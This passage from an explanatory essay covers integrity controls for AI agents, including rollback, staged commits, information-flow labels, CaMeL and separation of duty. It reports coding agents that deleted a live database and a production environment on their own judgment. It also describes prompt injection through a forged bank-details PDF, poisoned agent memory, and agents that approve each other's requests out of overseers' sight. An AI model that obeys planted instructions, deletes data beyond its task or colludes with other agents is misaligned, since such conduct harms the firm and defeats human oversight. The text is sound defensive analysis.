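Suppose the agent orders chairs (*T*₁), pays a deposit (*T*₂) and fails to book a delivery (*T*₃). It then asks for the deposit back (*C*₂) and cancels the order (*C*₁). In the meantime, other people can see the order and the deposit and may act on them, for example by throwing out the old chairs. A firm can reduce the damage by leaving the hardest-to-reverse steps until last.

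*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply these ideas to agents. When SagaLLM sets up a workflow, it uses a language model to plan the compensating actions, which it runs in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, and an undo agent reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. A model can get a compensating action wrong, for instance by asking the wrong vendor for a refund, so EffectMatch treats compensation as a new action that needs its own approval.

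Rollback mechanisms are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found any in only 27 of 435 works. The survey recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it. A firm that later discovers a false delivery record can then find the payments that relied on it.

### EffectMatch: comparing the result with the approval

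EffectMatch compares two lists of changes. *A* contains the changes that the application approved beforehand, and *E* contains the changes that the run actually made. Repeated items count separately, so one payment of $4,800 isn't the same as two. For the invoice with the trigger, the lists are:

*A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

*E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification for invoice 4711}

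The comparison has three possible results:

| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | *E* is complete and *E* = *A* |
| Diverged | *E* is complete and *E* ≠ *A* |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch can't establish that *E* is complete |

This result has diverged. EffectMatch rolls back both changes, and the invoice stays pending.

The hard part is establishing that *E* is complete. EffectMatch first examines the routes by which the agent's database connection could change data or send something out. It must be able to observe or block each one, and it does not start if it finds a route it can't classify. It then runs the command in a transaction that it keeps open. Logging triggers record every write to the protected tables, including writes by other triggers. Some triggers normally run just before a transaction ends, so EffectMatch runs them early, while it can still undo their work.

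Many remote services can't hold a change for inspection. If EffectMatch controls the only route to such a service, it builds the request from *A*, attaches an idempotency key and reads back the result. Otherwise, it can only restrict the requests that pass through it and examine any available evidence afterwards. Either way, a wrong result stays in place, but EffectMatch blocks the tasks that depend on it. It also saves its decision, so a program that starts after a crash won't treat the failed step as a success.

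Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, and introduced the faults themselves. In one task, a customer cancels an undelivered phone case but keeps the phone from the same order. The correct refund is 35, and the researchers changed it to 36. For 12 tasks, they worked out *A* independently from the request, the initial data and the business rules. For a larger set of 206, they used the saved result of an earlier clean run as *A*. They ran each combination of task and fault three times. The table shows how many runs committed a wrong result. Its middle column covers a conventional workflow that discards its changes when a tool reports an error.

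| Tasks | Fault | No check | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Missing write | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12 | Repeated write | 9 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12 | Changed value | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12 | Extra field changed | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 206 | Missing write | 354 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |
| 206 | Repeated write | 138 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |

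In the 12 tasks, 39 combinations of task and fault gave a wrong result, and EffectMatch rejected all 39 every time. In the other nine combinations, the repeated write did not change the result, and EffectMatch correctly accepted it. EffectMatch also committed every run without a fault. In the larger set, the conventional workflow discarded 21 of the 618 clean runs because a tool had reported an error, even though the run later recovered.

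The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers put the faults in data that EffectMatch compares, and a program that has the exact right answer will detect any difference from it. In the larger test, that answer came from a run that had already done the task correctly, which a firm wouldn't have in advance. The 12 tasks are better evidence because they show that someone can work out the right result independently, though each task needed a handwritten specification.

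A smaller database test shows more clearly what checking the result adds. An AgentSpec rule that inspected the SQL rejected all nine unapproved writes that were visible in it. The same rule missed all 27 wrong results caused by hidden triggers, which EffectMatch stopped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary postcondition check inside the transaction could also reject an extra write if it had the same *A* and a complete *E*.

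The researchers also ran three live agents on six tasks, 54 times with EffectMatch and 54 times without. The agents produced the correct result in all 108 runs, so EffectMatch had no errors to catch. The test mainly shows that EffectMatch can work with real agents without blocking correct results. But three correct results weren't saved at first, and the researchers had to fix how EffectMatch handled the end of a run.

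### Cordon: a whole task as one transaction

Cordon, the system from Chen and colleagues, applies the three phases of prepare, validate, and commit or abort to an entire task. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so it can trace the secret key in their earlier example from the log to the chat message.

In one of the researchers' cases, an agent runs a helper command that looks routine but adds data to the configuration file for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. The request doesn't mention this file. Cordon runs the command on a copy, finds the change to a sensitive file and blocks it. In another case, a cleanup command deletes many files in a folder where the agent is allowed to work. A sandbox permits each deletion, but Cordon counts the staged deletions and aborts when they exceed a limit.

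Chen and colleagues created 45 such workflows by combining nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk. Without protection, the agent committed a violation in all 45. The existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage was done. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

The same researchers built Cordon, the workflows and the adapters that stood in for the existing defences. Many of the workflows spread the evidence of a violation over several steps, which is the situation Cordon is designed for. The 14 is a total across all nine categories, so it doesn't give the success rate of any single defence or of several combined. Since every workflow contained a violation, a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45.

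Results on ordinary tasks suggest that Cordon doesn't simply block everything. On part of τ-bench, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it completed every task both with and without Cordon. The experiments are good evidence that judging a whole task can reveal violations that narrower checks miss, but they don't show how many Cordon would catch in workflows that somebody else designed.

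Chen and colleagues also tested rollback on five scripted failures, three times each. After Cordon's rollback, the task could continue in all 15 trials. The restore and reset commands in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, failed in all 15, typically leaving 73 differences because they ignore files that Git doesn't track. With Git's cleanup command added, 12 trials succeeded, but the combination still didn't restore changed file permissions.

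### The PocketOS deletion and Railway's delay

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder said the deletion took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of chaos (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided that a deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing it. It found a Railway access token on the user's machine and called `volumeDelete`, a function in Railway's API (its interface for programs). The token was valid, so Railway deleted the storage immediately, with no way to undo it. Someone who deleted the same storage through Railway's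 dashboard, its website for customers, would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

After the call, the customer's backups also appeared to be gone. Railway recovered the data, which the founder confirmed on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then introduced the 48-hour delay for deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

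Excessive permission was clearly part of the cause, because the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment, and one for a test environment would have prevented this deletion and probably still let the agent do its job. Railway accepts some of the blame, because its process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

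The design of the deletion procedure was at least as important. Somebody has to be able to delete storage, and that person can also pick the wrong database or run a faulty script. Railway had already decided that deletions should be reversible for 48 hours, but it had built this delay into only one of its two deletion procedures, and the agent used the other. Narrower tokens reduce the number of agents that can make this mistake, while a delay limits the damage no matter who makes it.

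A delayed deletion commits automatically unless somebody objects, whereas EffectMatch commits only after a check succeeds. The delay is much easier to build because nobody has to specify the right outcome. But it works only if somebody notices a mistake in time and the agent can't skip the waiting period. It also doesn't suit payments very well, because a firm that holds every transfer for 48 hours will pay some bills late.

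### Routes around the check and the cost of waiting

Staging covers only the changes that pass through it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can rewind a session to an earlier point, but Anthropic notes that this doesn't restore files changed by shell commands. Rewinding may therefore undo the agent's direct edits but leave the effects of its scripts. Cordon either blocks tools it can't observe or lets them run and records that they crossed its boundary, but it can't guarantee that the effects of those it lets run can be undone.

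The checks take little time. EffectMatch added about a millisecond to a typical task in local tests, and checking the routes out of a database added about 15 milliseconds. Waiting for approval takes longer. In Cordon's 45 workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted every request. Rejecting risky requests reduced the average to 23.6 seconds because those tasks ended early.

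Locks can also delay other people. EffectMatch locks all the protected tables, 11 to 13 of them in its database tests, from before the agent's command runs until the transaction ends. This is acceptable for a single payment, but if an agent spent an hour repairing the ledger in one transaction, the bookkeeper couldn't record anything during that hour. Committing each repair separately, as in a saga, would avoid the wait, but the next payment run could then use half-repaired books.

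A strict check can also hold up correct work. In one series of tests, Zhang and colleagues stopped 90 runs after EffectMatch had saved the correct data but before it had saved its decision. No dependent work could start until somebody reconciled the records. For a payment, this caution is probably worthwhile, since the alternative is to guess whether the money has gone out.

### Who states the expected outcome

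Zhang and colleagues insist that the agent must not supply *A* or *E*. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay invoice 203 and it pays invoice 230 by mistake. If *A* came from the agent's own call, it would also contain 230 and match *E* exactly. The application or the person who set the task must state the expected changes, and the database must report the actual ones.

For a routine payment, a program can work out the expected changes from the user's request and the firm's records, much as in the postcondition of `pay_invoice`. This calculation does not depend on how the agent will do the job. But a firm that can write such a program for every task may not need an agent to choose the changes.

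For open-ended work, such as repairing a damaged ledger, nobody knows the exact result in advance. The firm can still stage the repair, test the ledger's invariants and have a person review the list of changes. Railway similarly lets customers inspect changes to their servers before the changes take effect. In *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, Beránek (2026) proposes checking both the planned change and its staged result when an agent merges records about the same person or company, but hasn't built or tested such a system. These weaker checks will miss some errors that a comparison with *A* would catch. For example, a repair that charges the chairs to the wrong department leaves the books balanced, and a reviewer may overlook the error in a long list of changes.

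Even when the match is exact, what it shows depends on where *A* came from. The $4,800 for the chairs comes from the vendor's invoice, so a match shows only that the firm paid what the vendor asked.

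## Untrusted input and the right to change protected data

In wrong act (d), the changed bank details, the agent enters a false account number that it found in a PDF. Clark and Wilson's rule C5 addresses this kind of error by requiring a procedure to validate or reject any input it receives.

The rule is easy to satisfy for some inputs. For example, a programmer can show that `pay_invoice` rejects every invalid amount. The rule is harder to satisfy for an account number, because a procedure can test the number's length and format, but the firm's own tables may not show whether the account belongs to the vendor.

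### Biba's model and data entry

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from the 1970s, avoids the problem by giving every program and every piece of data an integrity level. A program may not read data below its own level or write data above it, so untrusted, low-integrity data can never affect protected, high-integrity data. *SPA* (2026) restates this for AI agents as the rule that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs.

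Under Biba's rules, an agent that reads the PDF can't write to the vendor table, which prevents wrong act (d). But invoice 203 also came from the vendor, so the agent couldn't enter the invoice either. Clark and Wilson objected that taking in outside data is most of what a data-entry system does. In Biba's model, taking in such data requires a trusted program exempt from the usual rules. Their rule C5 instead makes such programs a normal part of the system and states what each must guarantee.

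### Why nobody can certify the model

A language model can't give that guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the model processes its context as one stream of tokens (short pieces of text), which may come from several sources. The user's request and the text of the PDF arrive in the same form. A database can receive a command and its values separately, so that a value never becomes part of the command, but a language model has no such separation.

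There is also no exact rule for which texts count as instructions. "Use the account below from now on" is an instruction if the user writes it, but only something to report if it appears in an email the user wants summarised. Tests can cover only a tiny share of the texts an agent might read.

Prompt injection is the resulting failure of C5, in which unconstrained text enters the model and the model outputs a command that has the agent's permissions. In wrong act (d), the agent opens an email to look for invoices, which brings the text of the PDF into the model's context. The model follows the notice and writes a call to change the vendor's account number, and the access list allows the call.

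Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and use filters to remove them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks defeated one combination of such defences every time and 12 others about as easily.

Newer models resist the standard test attacks much better than older ones. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model tested resisted all 105 attacks in the office-chat part of the AgentDojo benchmark, even with no policy enforced. But *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that an undefended agent that resisted every selected AgentDojo attack still failed in 17.5% of newly generated cases. A perfect score on a well-known benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks.

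### Labels that record the source

Information-flow control takes the decision away from the model. It attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses this method. Its integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted, and they combine like this:

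T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

A result is therefore trusted only if all its inputs are. An action with serious consequences may run only if the model chose it in a trusted context. In the simplest version, the whole conversation has one label. Once the agent opens the PDF, that label becomes U, and the system blocks the change of account number. It also blocks every payment for the rest of the task, so the firm has Biba's problem again.

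FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. It stores the PDF in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or to a second, quarantined model that reads the text but can't call tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into another variable, so the planner's context stays trusted.

Sometimes the planner needs an answer from untrusted data before it can choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no. A policy may then let the planner see the answer and still act, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. But the answer can still be wrong, for example when the question is whether the vendor has changed banks. A ten-digit account number carries about 33 bits, and restricting the answer to ten digits doesn't ensure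 that the number is the vendor's.

Costa and colleagues tested a version of FIDES without the restricted answer types on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks across all four parts of the benchmark, after the researchers removed misjudged cases, and the share of banking tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Banking tasks completed |
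|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 98.8% |
| One label for the conversation, enforced | 0 | 37.5% |
| FIDES, labels not enforced | 21 | 65.0% |
| FIDES, labels enforced | 0 | 52.5% |

The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, which a firm can't do for attacks it hasn't seen. The loss of banking tasks is largely intended, because many of them ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting transaction. Paying a bill that arrives by email is the same kind of task.

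Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to label-based defenses, because companies often require a person to approve every important action of an undefended agent. Counting only tasks finished without asking anyone, an undefended agent running o3-mini under this approval rule completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, which tells the planner about the labels and policies, completed 59.1%.

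Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. Endorsing data is risky for the bill-paying agent, however. A user who endorses the PDF because the invoice looks right also marks the notice about the new bank account as trusted.

Another difficulty is label creep, in which restrictive labels spread to more and more of the work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread among agents that share a task, without running any language models. Their labels marked sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data spread by the same rule. Connecting agents directly and giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents each reduced the spread. No arrangement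 prevented it completely, so a system also needs some way to remove labels safely.

One approach is to estimate which inputs affected a result and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) tested this with an integrity policy like the one in FIDES, and none of 34 attack calls got through. The test was small, so a true failure rate of several percent could easily have produced the same result.

### A plan written before the agent reads the data

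CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the planner write the whole program before it receives any outside text. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, a privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program, and a quarantined model handles untrusted text when the program needs it. For invoice 203, the program might be:

```
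bill = read_invoice(203)
pay_invoice(203, bill.open)
```

No line changes an account number, and nothing in the PDF can add one. Suppose the user instead asks the agent to enter any new bank details from this week's emails:

```
number = quarantined_model("What is the new account number?", pdf)
update_vendor("chair vendor", number)
```

This program does what the user asked and records the false number. CaMeL has a second mechanism to prevent that. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and a policy uses the tags to allow or deny each tool call. The firm could set a policy that refuses any account number from an email, but this would also block genuine changes of bank that vendors send by email.

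Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. They left the tag policies off, so the results show only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the reduction came from the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 already resisted all 949 attacks, and Claude Fable 5 failed in 1.5%.

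CaMeL made the agents less useful. On a separate set of industrial tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, though by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planner must write code to handle a tool's reply before it has seen one. On the new attack cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter out planted instructions, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in attacks may be only two cases, while the difference in completed tasks would be about 25.

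CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Suppose one agent summarises the week's emails and includes the summary in its request to a payment agent. The payment agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, including any text that originated in the PDF. Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test involved such a handover. They stopped these attacks by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels, which lowered task success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points.

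### Facts without authority

An agent often has to use facts from an untrusted document. For example, the notice about the new bank account is worth reporting to the bookkeeper even if the agent may not act on it. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) bases its system on letting untrusted text inform the agent's reasoning while allowing only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent to authorize an action.

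Before each agent action, AIRGuard identifies the operation, its target, its effect and the source that prompted it. It then checks whether the task or policy covers the action. It also estimates the risk, for instance by inspecting a script before the agent runs it. If the estimated risk is high, AIRGuard may ask the user or block the action, but a low estimate doesn't authorize an action the task doesn't cover.

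On AgentTrap, a benchmark of attacks hidden in add-on instructions and scripts, AIRGuard reduced the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%. It also reduced the model's success rate on harmless tasks from 90% to 72% on the DTAP-150 benchmark. Giving the agent the same policy only as a prompt was much less effective. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, the prompt reduced attack success from 22% to 17%, while the full system reduced it to 4%.

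AIRGuard doesn't provide a strict guarantee, because estimating risk involves judgment. Of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that still succeeded against two GPT models, 11 did so because AIRGuard didn't classify the decisive action as dangerous.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the distinction to each field of a tool call. A log file that an outsider could have written may supply the path of a file that needs repair, once trusted code has checked the path. The same log can't fill the field that records whether somebody has approved the repair, even if it contains the word "approved". Similarly, an email could supply an invoice number for the bill-paying agent to look up, but not an account number for the vendor table.

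This is stricter than checking the format. In 192 test cases, format checks alone let every unauthorized action run, and Santos-Grueiro's system let none. In 400 coding tasks, the system again allowed no unauthorized action, and the agents safely completed 231. Another 73 failed because the model's output was malformed, 61 because the system found no authorization for the change, and 35 because the authorized change didn't solve the problem. Santos-Grueiro wrote the policies for these tests, and a firm that classified a field wrongly wouldn't get the same protection.

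### Authority of an agent's memory

Labels must also last as long as the data does. An agent may read the notice in March, save a note that the chair vendor has a new account number, and use the note to pay a bill in May. The note is in the agent's own words and may not show that the account number came from a PDF.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a system that records the origin of each memory when the agent saves it, based on the channel through which the information arrived. Any summary of untrusted text remains untrusted. An untrusted memory can lead to a payment only if two independent trusted sources, such as the firm's own registry and the bank, confirm the relevant value, or if the user approves the specific payment. The approval covers one tool, recipient and amount, and works only once.

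Louck tested the system with eight models on simulated tasks such as payments and changes of settings. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks succeeded, as did 68% of attacks in which the untrusted origin was no longer apparent. With the system, none did. It also allowed every legitimate action that two sources had confirmed. Where they hadn't, the user had to approve the action, and Louck doesn't know how often real firms have two suitable sources. (The study also reports that a defence in the style of CaMeL and FIDES failed badly, but it tested a simplified stand-in that assumed the memory was clean.)

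The requirement protects data only to the extent that the sources are independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three sources stopped them. Two sources that get their data from the same supplier should count as one, but the system can apply this rule only if somebody has recorded that they share a supplier.

### Trusted sources and false values

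None of these systems can verify that a value is true. An attacker who controls the vendor's real email account can send a false account number, or a bookkeeper can copy an outdated one from an old contract. Once an authorized person enters either number in the vendor table, later payments use it as trusted data, and all its labels are valid.

Format checks don't help much here either. International bank account numbers contain two check digits that catch most typing errors, but a thief's account number also passes the check because the account is real. Qin and colleagues make the same point about email addresses, which can be valid and appear in a document the agent has read, yet belong to someone who shouldn't receive the message.

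An agent can also go wrong using only trusted data. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels don't prevent a model from misreading its task, so the agent could still pay invoice 230 instead of 203. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw only the trusted fields, including the amounts and dates. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The benchmark counted this as a success, and FIDES allowed the change because the agent had used only trusted data. But a large payment can be ordinary, and in that case the agent would have changed the password unnecessarily.

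The firm needs to confirm a new account number with someone who knows which account the vendor uses, through a channel that the notice didn't supply. A clerk can call the vendor on a phone number the firm already had on file. Calling the number in the PDF might only reach the person who wrote the PDF.

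## Separation of duty and the two-person rule

The agent finds a vendor's new account number, and the clerk, acting as a second party, phones the vendor to confirm it before it enters the vendor table. A firm can also involve a second party by assigning the steps of a task to different parties, requiring two approvals for one act, or having somebody review the act later.

### Divided steps, double approval and later review

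Separation of duty divides a task among several people, as in Clark and Wilson's four-step purchase. This helps because each person sees something the others don't. In wrong act (e), the agent pays for chairs that never came. If the duties were separated, the warehouse clerk would have no delivery to record, so invoice 203 would have no matching record and the payment would stop. If only 35 of the 40 chairs arrived, the records would show that the firm owes $4,200, not $4,800.

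The two-person rule requires two people to approve or perform a single act. Suppose the bookkeeper and a manager must both approve the agent's payment of $4,800. They look at the same invoice and neither has been to the warehouse, so they may well approve a payment for missing chairs. The rule is more useful for acts that don't divide into steps, such as deleting a database or raising the agent's payment limit, where the main danger is that one party acts alone, by mistake or on purpose.

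Reviewing actions afterward doesn't delay them, and the reviewer can see how they turned out. A stock count at the end of the month would show that the chairs were missing, although the vendor would already have the money. Reviewers can also check only a sample. If an auditor examines one payment in ten at random, a single false bill has a 90% chance of being missed, but somebody who submits one every month for a year has a 72% chance of being caught.

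| Arrangement | Main protection | Payment for the missing chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Divided steps | Each step adds information from a different party | Stopped, if the warehouse clerk reports truthfully |
| Two approvals | Nobody can act alone | Stopped only if an approver asks about the delivery |
| Later review | Errors come to light, and repeated fraud becomes risky | Found after the money has gone |

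An agent can safely perform one of the four steps in the purchase. The bill-paying agent can pay while a person in the warehouse records deliveries. If the firm, to save time, also lets the agent record deliveries from the delivery notes that vendors email, the protection disappears, because a single forged PDF could lead the agent to record a false delivery and pay for it.

### Static and dynamic separation

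A system can enforce separation of duty in two ways, a distinction that goes back to Ravi Sandhu (1988) and to Nash and Poland (1990). Under static separation, each person has a fixed role, and nobody may hold two roles that conflict. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold several roles but may not use two of them on the same item. In Sandhu's example of dynamic separation, one clerk prepares a cheque, a supervisor approves it and a different clerk issues it. Either clerk may prepare or issue cheques, but neither may do both for the same cheque.

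Static separation can hold up work for no good reason. Suppose a firm has four employees, and Ben is ill on the day the chairs arrive.

| Step | Static separation | Dynamic separation |
|---|---|---|
| Order the chairs | Ana | Ana |
| Record their arrival | Only Ben may do this | Carla |
| Record the invoice | Carla | Dev |
| Authorise payment | Dev | Ben, when he is back |

Both columns involve four different people, but only the dynamic rule lets the firm rearrange the steps according to how urgent each one is. Someone has to be there to receive a delivery on the day it arrives, while a payment can usually wait a week.

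Static separation can also fail when someone changes roles. Suppose Ana, who works in purchasing, orders chairs from a company she has made up. On Wednesday she moves to the warehouse, and the administrator correctly removes her old role. On Thursday she records that the chairs have arrived. She never held two conflicting roles at once, but she performed two of the four steps on the same order.

A dynamic rule prevents this. If who(*k*, *i*) is the party that performed step *k* on item *i*, the rule is:

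who(*j*, *i*) ≠ who(*k*, *i*) whenever *j* ≠ *k*

To test this, the system has to record who performed each step on each order, and the people or agents who perform the steps must not be able to edit that record. Clark and Wilson's lists contain no such history, so a firm that follows their model has to write the dynamic rule into the procedures, as it does for rules about the sequence of steps.

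The dynamic rule also depends on which identity the system records for each action. Some systems give an agent a new, short-lived identity for every run. If the agent orders chairs in one run and records their arrival in another, the two identities differ and the rule allows both actions. If several agents share one account, the rule blocks them from working on the same order even when different people are responsible for them.

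### The rule in standards and law

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US standards agency, lists separation of duties and double approval as different measures. Under the first, AC-5, an organisation identifies and documents which duties need to be split between people, and sets access permissions to match. For example, people who administer access control shouldn't also administer audits. Double approval, AC-3(2), requires "two authorized individuals" to approve certain actions. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when public safety needs an immediate response. In both cases, the organisation decides which duties or actions the measure covers.

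An agent probably doesn't count as one of the two authorized individuals, because NIST writes of "processes acting on behalf of users" where it means to include software. The explanation of AC-5 is looser. It refers to dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", and an agent could hold a role. NIST has also proposed supplementary guidelines that apply the catalogue to single agents and multi-agent systems.

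The EU's AI Act is clearer, but its two-person rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Under Article 14(5), whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An AI system can't be either of them. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where national or EU law treats two checks as disproportionate.

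According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It can be enough for the system's logs to record their separate checks. The rule therefore ensures that a second person looks at the match, but that person need not be independent of the operator's employer.

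Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The law left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but its final text (Council of the EU, 2026) moves the start date for these biometric systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

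Neither text requires a firm to have two people approve an agent's $4,800 payment. A firm that wants this has to decide for itself who counts as the second person.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

The agent's identity mattered in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage mentioned earlier, in which an agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. According to the report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. A change like this would normally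 have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't need it.

Amazon disputes the report. In its statement, the company attributes the outage to user error in the form of a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one cost-management service in one region, and calls the report's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. In comments to the press, Amazon added that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

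In both accounts, the agent acted with an engineer's permissions, and those permissions allowed too much. The accounts differ on whether it matters that the engineer's tool was an AI agent. It matters somewhat for separation of duty, because Kiro requests authorisation from the engineer running it. This gives the engineer a chance to notice a bad plan, but it doesn't involve a second person.

Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This rule is consistent with either user error or agent error, because a second reviewer can catch both, though The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile with the explanation of user error. The Stack makes the better criticism that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If an agent works under an engineer's name, a colleague who approves the engineer's access might also be letting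 the agent do anything the engineer can do, with no further review of the agent's plan.

### Who counts as a second party

One way to judge whether two parties are separate is to trace each back to a person. Let *c*(*x*) be the person who controls party *x*, where humans control themselves and an agent's controller is whoever sets its tasks. Then *x* and *y* can be separate only if *c*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*y*).

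Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay invoice 203 and then approves the payment it prepares. The log shows two parties, but the bookkeeper controls both. The approval can still catch the agent's mistakes, because the bookkeeper knows which invoice to expect and has a fair chance of noticing a payment on invoice 230. It does not protect the firm from the bookkeeper's own mistakes or from a bookkeeper who wants to pay a made-up vendor.

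Even this limited check can disappear if the agent uses the bookkeeper's login. If the agent can open the approval page, it may be able to press the button itself, and the log will record the approval as the bookkeeper's. The firm can give the agent its own identity, with a record of whose task it is carrying out, and accept approvals only through something the agent can't use, such as an app on the bookkeeper's phone.

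The same problem arises when one person runs two agents. A manager with one agent that orders goods and another that records deliveries could tell the first to order from a made-up vendor and the second to record that the goods arrived. Without agents, a dishonest manager would have to persuade a colleague to take part. Clark and Wilson's suggestion that two people register each new user seems even more important for agents, because a manager can create them in minutes. The registration would have to name each agent's controller so that the system can test *c*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*y*) instead of only comparing account names.

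Two agents with different controllers can still approve each other's work without any person considering it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an analysis in which the company Kovrr argues that separation of duties works because people can't approve their own requests, whereas agents can by routing them through each other. Suppose the purchasing agent and the payment agent each have instructions to keep work moving. The purchasing agent asks the payment agent to confirm an order, and the payment agent later asks the purchasing agent to confirm the bill. Each request has a second party's approval, but neither the purchasing manager nor the bookkeeper has seen either request.

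An agent can still be a useful second party. Microsoft's guidance on AI agents, which Jing also cites, gives the example of financial services firms where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The second agent's usefulness depends largely on what it can see. If it compares the invoice with the warehouse's delivery scans, it adds information that the first agent may not have had. If it reads only the invoice and the first agent's explanation, a forged invoice can mislead both. Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake when reading the same document.

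The firm can therefore set three conditions for a second party: a different person controls it, it has its own information, and a person makes the decision. A warehouse clerk who counts the chairs meets all three. An agent that the warehouse runs and that reads the warehouse's scanners meets the first two, which may be enough for a $4,800 payment but not for raising the payment limit.

### Approval of an agent's code

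Software teams met this problem early because their agents write so much code. On GitHub, a platform for sharing code, developers propose changes in pull requests, and a team can require one or more approvals before merging a change into the main version. Developers generally can't approve their own pull requests. But when a developer asks GitHub's agent, Copilot, to write the change, the pull request is in Copilot's name, so a rule that compares only names would let the developer approve it.

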